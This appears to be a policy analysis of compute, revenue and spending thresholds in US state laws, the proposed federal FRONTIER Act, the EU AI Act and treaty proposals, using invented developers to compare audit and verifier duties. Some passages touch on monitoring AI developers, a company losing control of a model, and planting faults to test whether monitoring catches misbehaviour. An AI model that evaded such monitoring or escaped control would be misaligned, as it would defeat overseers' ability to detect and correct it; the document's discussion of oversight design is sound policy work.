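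Staying just below a compute threshold is cheap. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cuts it to 10^26, which is not "greater than" the FRONTIER Act's limit. By the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the smaller run sets the developer back by about 20 days of ordinary progress in algorithms:

0.168 × ln(1.1) ÷ 0.297 ≈ 0.054 years

Many companies would accept that to avoid an audit. The bill makes avoiding one harder by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so the developer would also have to stop improving the model.

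Revenue and research spending are harder to trim, and they appear in a company's accounts. A threshold set high enough also spares startups. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, gave this reason for tying coverage to research investment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). However, a revenue test misses a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing, however capable its models are.

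Changes in computing prices also affect which systems a dollar threshold covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The 96-day run on 30,000 H100s takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, it would cost $138 million and exceed the threshold. At $1.40 an hour, the same run would cost $97 million and fall below it, although the model would be just as dangerous.

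Measured capability comes closest to what legislators care about. A rule based on it would cover a small company whose model can help design a pathogen and leave out a big company whose model can't. But somebody has to run the tests, and the results depend on how hard they try. A company near the threshold has a reason not to try very hard. The results also arrive only once a model exists, perhaps after engineers have started using it. The EU AI Act uses capability to correct its compute threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include test results and numbers of users, and the provider of a model above it can argue that its model poses no such risk.

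A record of incidents shows which companies have already had trouble, but it doesn't help regulators anticipate a company's first incident. It also favors companies that don't search their logs, because they find fewer incidents to record.

### The thresholds in current laws and proposals

Most laws combine a compute test with a financial one. California and New York use the same pair of tests, as did Utah's HB 286, a bill that failed this year. Illinois's SB 315 belongs with them, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the three states' laws as closely related.

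Proposals for international agreements mostly rely on compute alone. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight and found training limits in four: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and the draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

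| Law or proposal | Compute (training operations) | Money | Effect of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Duties of a large developer |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Duties of a large developer |
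| FRONTIER Act, large tier | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework, yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing outside assessment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | Shutdown controls, emergency orders |
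| Anthropic's framework | Very large models | Per year: AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Tests, safety plans, outside reviews |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22; 10^24 | None | Approval and monitoring; ban |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25; 10^27 | None | License; ban |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25; 10^27 | None | License; ban |

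The size of training run that proposals would ban varies by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set the lowest limit, 10^24 operations, which is a hundredth of the size that brings a company under the FRONTIER Act. They would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilization, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could pass 10^22 operations, the threshold for requiring approval, in 18 days. It would need about five years to reach 10^24, so its owner could hardly carry out a prohibited run.

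A limit on computing speed can constrain developers more than a limit on total training computation. *A Narrow Path* would also ban clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second. At exactly that speed, a run of 10^27 operations would take more than three years, so few developers would get near the training limit. *Keep the Future Human* would allow ten times that speed, at which the same run would take 116 days.

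Whether a developer must meet all of a law's thresholds or only one matters as much as the numbers. Suppose a company trains a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI development. It counts as a large developer under California's law, but its $900 million of spending over three years leaves it outside the FRONTIER Act's large tier. The bill as introduced would also override the related state requirements, so this company would have fewer duties if Congress passed it.

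### Three developers under the FRONTIER Act

The next table takes three invented companies through the bill. Revenue and spending cover the previous 36 months.

| | Startup | Mid-sized developer | Leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Revenue | $20 million | $400 million | $60 billion |
| AI development spending | $30 million | $3 billion | $70 billion |
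| Tier | None | Large | Very large |
| Report when releasing a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report of critical safety incidents | No | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Published framework and yearly audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed outside verifier | No | No | Yes, reporting at least every six months |

**The startup** has no obligations to the government while it trains its own small models, but its position is less clear if it fine-tunes a large open-weight model. The bill counts compute from the original training run plus any compute a developer uses to modify "a preceding foundation model." If someone else used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train the original, a week of fine-tuning could arguably make the startup a frontier developer. It would then have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report with each release, though it would not need an audit. Adding a sentence that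 excludes other companies' compute would remove the ambiguity.

**The mid-sized developer** must register with the Commerce Department, pay a fee, and publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also send the department a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Each year an outside auditor with access to records, systems and staff checks whether the company has followed its framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the company still picks and pays the auditor, and the bill forbids only payments that depend on the result. The plants in Gujarat also picked and paid their auditors, who missed most violations.

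**The leading laboratory** has these duties too, and must also hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier judges whether the laboratory's precautions are adequate, including those for internal use, while the yearly auditor checks only whether the laboratory kept its commitments. The verifier can request unredacted records and speak to staff, and it sends its reports to the department and the laboratory at the same time. The laboratory then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether those fixes are enough. Breaking these rules can cost up to $1 million a day for each violation.

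The verifier applies a loose standard, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $50 billion to its users would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The definition doesn't require that the people who face the risk also get the benefit.

These assessments would also start late. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the department would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. If it licensed a first verifier that day, the laboratory would have another year to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until February 2029. The emergency power has fewer preconditions, and the Secretary of Commerce could use it to suspend a dangerous model from any frontier developer, including one in the lowest tier.

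### Gaps in the tiers

The most serious gap concerns a well-funded laboratory without customers, such as one that has spent $11 billion on AI development, earned almost nothing, and uses its best model only to build the next one. It would stay in the lowest tier because its revenue is below $50 million. It wouldn't owe a release report either, since the bill defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. The government would hear from the laboratory only after a critical safety incident, if the laboratory noticed one. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts summarizes it, would cover such a laboratory because either high revenue or high spending is enough to qualify.

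Some companies could also reduce their totals on paper. The bill adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary." Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary the developer owns directly. The sponsors surely didn't intend this, and a court might not accept it, but the wording is easy to fix now.

The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials must review the thresholds at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, yet better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. Raising one makes sense when computing power becomes so cheap and plentiful that ordinary companies begin to cross it. The European Commission, by contrast, can move the EU's compute threshold in either direction.

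### The bill in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day and, as of early September, lists no later action. The bill will expire unless it becomes law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

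Trahan's rewrite may use different criteria to select developers. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, it would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits from developers that pursue recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build its own successors largely without people. Some duties would then depend on what a developer does, not only on its size, and might apply to a laboratory that has no customers. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and audit bill, Broadband Breakfast reports. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation on frontier AI but considers its scope and timing uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

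### The argument over strictness

The Trump administration wants companies largely to police themselves. Its March 2026 legislative framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard," and the voluntary accord in September took the same approach. The administration has also opposed state bills. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

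Industry groups also make an argument about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The group also counted state AI bills of every kind, 1,134 of them in 2025, so its figure is of very little use for estimating the cost of auditing a handful of frontier developers.

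OpenAI has moved away from pure self-policing. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had never backed a federal mandate of this kind before, though it supported only parts of the bill. Compulsory audits would appeal to a company that has already promised to admit evaluators, because its competitors would have to admit them too.

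The day after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organizations asked Senate leaders to have the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards and to make independent audits compulsory. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They argued that the voluntary agreements had made frontier development more visible but would not be enough without binding federal standards. The FRONTIER Act would meet part of this request. Officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks and approve each verifier's methods, but a private organization would decide whether a particular laboratory's precautions were good enough. A government standard would be easier to enforce and harder for a friendly verifier to relax. However, it could be out of date within months, and nobody yet knows how to write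 a numerical limit for deception.

Scher and colleagues think no level of supervision is enough for the most capable systems. In their view, nobody, including regulators, knows how to make an artificial superintelligence safe, so an inspector who found a fault could only demand that the developer stop. They therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt large training runs and restrict research on better algorithms, while letting people keep using current AI models. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist, and they think a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

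Much of this disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, a figure Scher and colleagues discuss, will find a yearly audit far too weak, while those who see today's incidents as ordinary software failures will see little reason to require more than incident reports. Both could still support some measures, such as inspections, because inspectors would produce evidence about who is right.

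Other critics worry that strict rules would protect the largest companies from competition, because fixed costs such as audits weigh more on smaller firms. The FRONTIER Act's high spending thresholds spare startups this burden, but a growing company must hire a licensed verifier within 90 days of entering the top tier. If the few verifiers are all busy with larger competitors, the company could be fined for a shortage it didn't cause. Letting the department extend the deadline when no verifier is available would help.

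The objection for open-weight models is that a developer can't control what others do with a published model, so it may be unable to promise that its precautions will last. The bill treats releasing a model's parameters as a substantial modification that calls for a new risk assessment. This is reasonable because nobody can reverse a release, but it could discourage releases that would help researchers and small companies. The revenue test could have the opposite effect, because a company that gives its models away may earn too little to enter the higher tiers, and would then face less scrutiny than a competitor that can still withdraw its model.

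### Moving up and down

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company changes tier only when its finances change, and the bill measures these on the first day of each month. Suppose a developer with $400 million in revenue has spent $30 million a month on AI development for three years, or $1.08 billion in total. If it cuts spending to $10 million a month, its three-year total falls by $20 million each month and drops below $1 billion after five months. The developer then leaves the large tier, although it may still be running the same model with the same permissions.

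Incidents and new capabilities don't change a company's tier. After a critical safety incident, the Commerce Department can order an extra assessment, but only of a very large developer. If the agent in the invented case belonged to the mid-sized developer, the department would receive an incident report and then have to wait for the yearly audit, unless the danger was great enough for an emergency order. In the top tier, verifiers can report more often than every six months if the risk grows.

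A better rule would let the agency place any frontier developer under closer oversight for a fixed period, such as six months, after it loses control of a model or a test result exceeds a published level. At the rate used earlier, four inspectors would cost about $1 million for six months, which is modest even if the alarm proves false. The law could set a longer period for a company that hid an incident than for one that reported it promptly, to avoid punishing honesty.

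Rules for moving a company to lighter oversight matter partly because evaluators are scarce, and those who stay at a company that no longer needs them can't work at one that does. A company that expects close monitoring to be permanent will also fight harder to avoid it, perhaps by reporting less. And if officials can continue the monitoring for as long as they like, they can seek unrelated favors in exchange for ending it.

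A clean record alone is weak evidence for relaxing oversight. A company that averages one incident every two years has a 78% chance of getting through any six months without one, and a 22% chance of getting through three years. Testers can get an answer faster by planting faults and checking whether the company's monitoring catches them. If it catches all of 30 planted faults, the overseer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten of that kind. This works only if the faults resemble real misbehavior and the staff don't know when to expect them.

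Existing texts offer two models for returning a developer to lighter oversight. Under the EU AI Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government must justify keeping an emergency order in place. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and each order must state what would end it. The company can apply for release at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Scher and colleagues would set a much harder test for ending their proposed halt, such as a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, but leave the exact conditions open.

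Close monitoring that expires unless new evidence justifies renewing it would suit a company placed under it after a single incident. It would suit the leading laboratories less well, because new models keep changing the risk and a lapse could leave an untested model unmonitored. Those laboratories could instead earn fewer visits or a narrower scope of monitoring, while evaluators kept their access to the logs.
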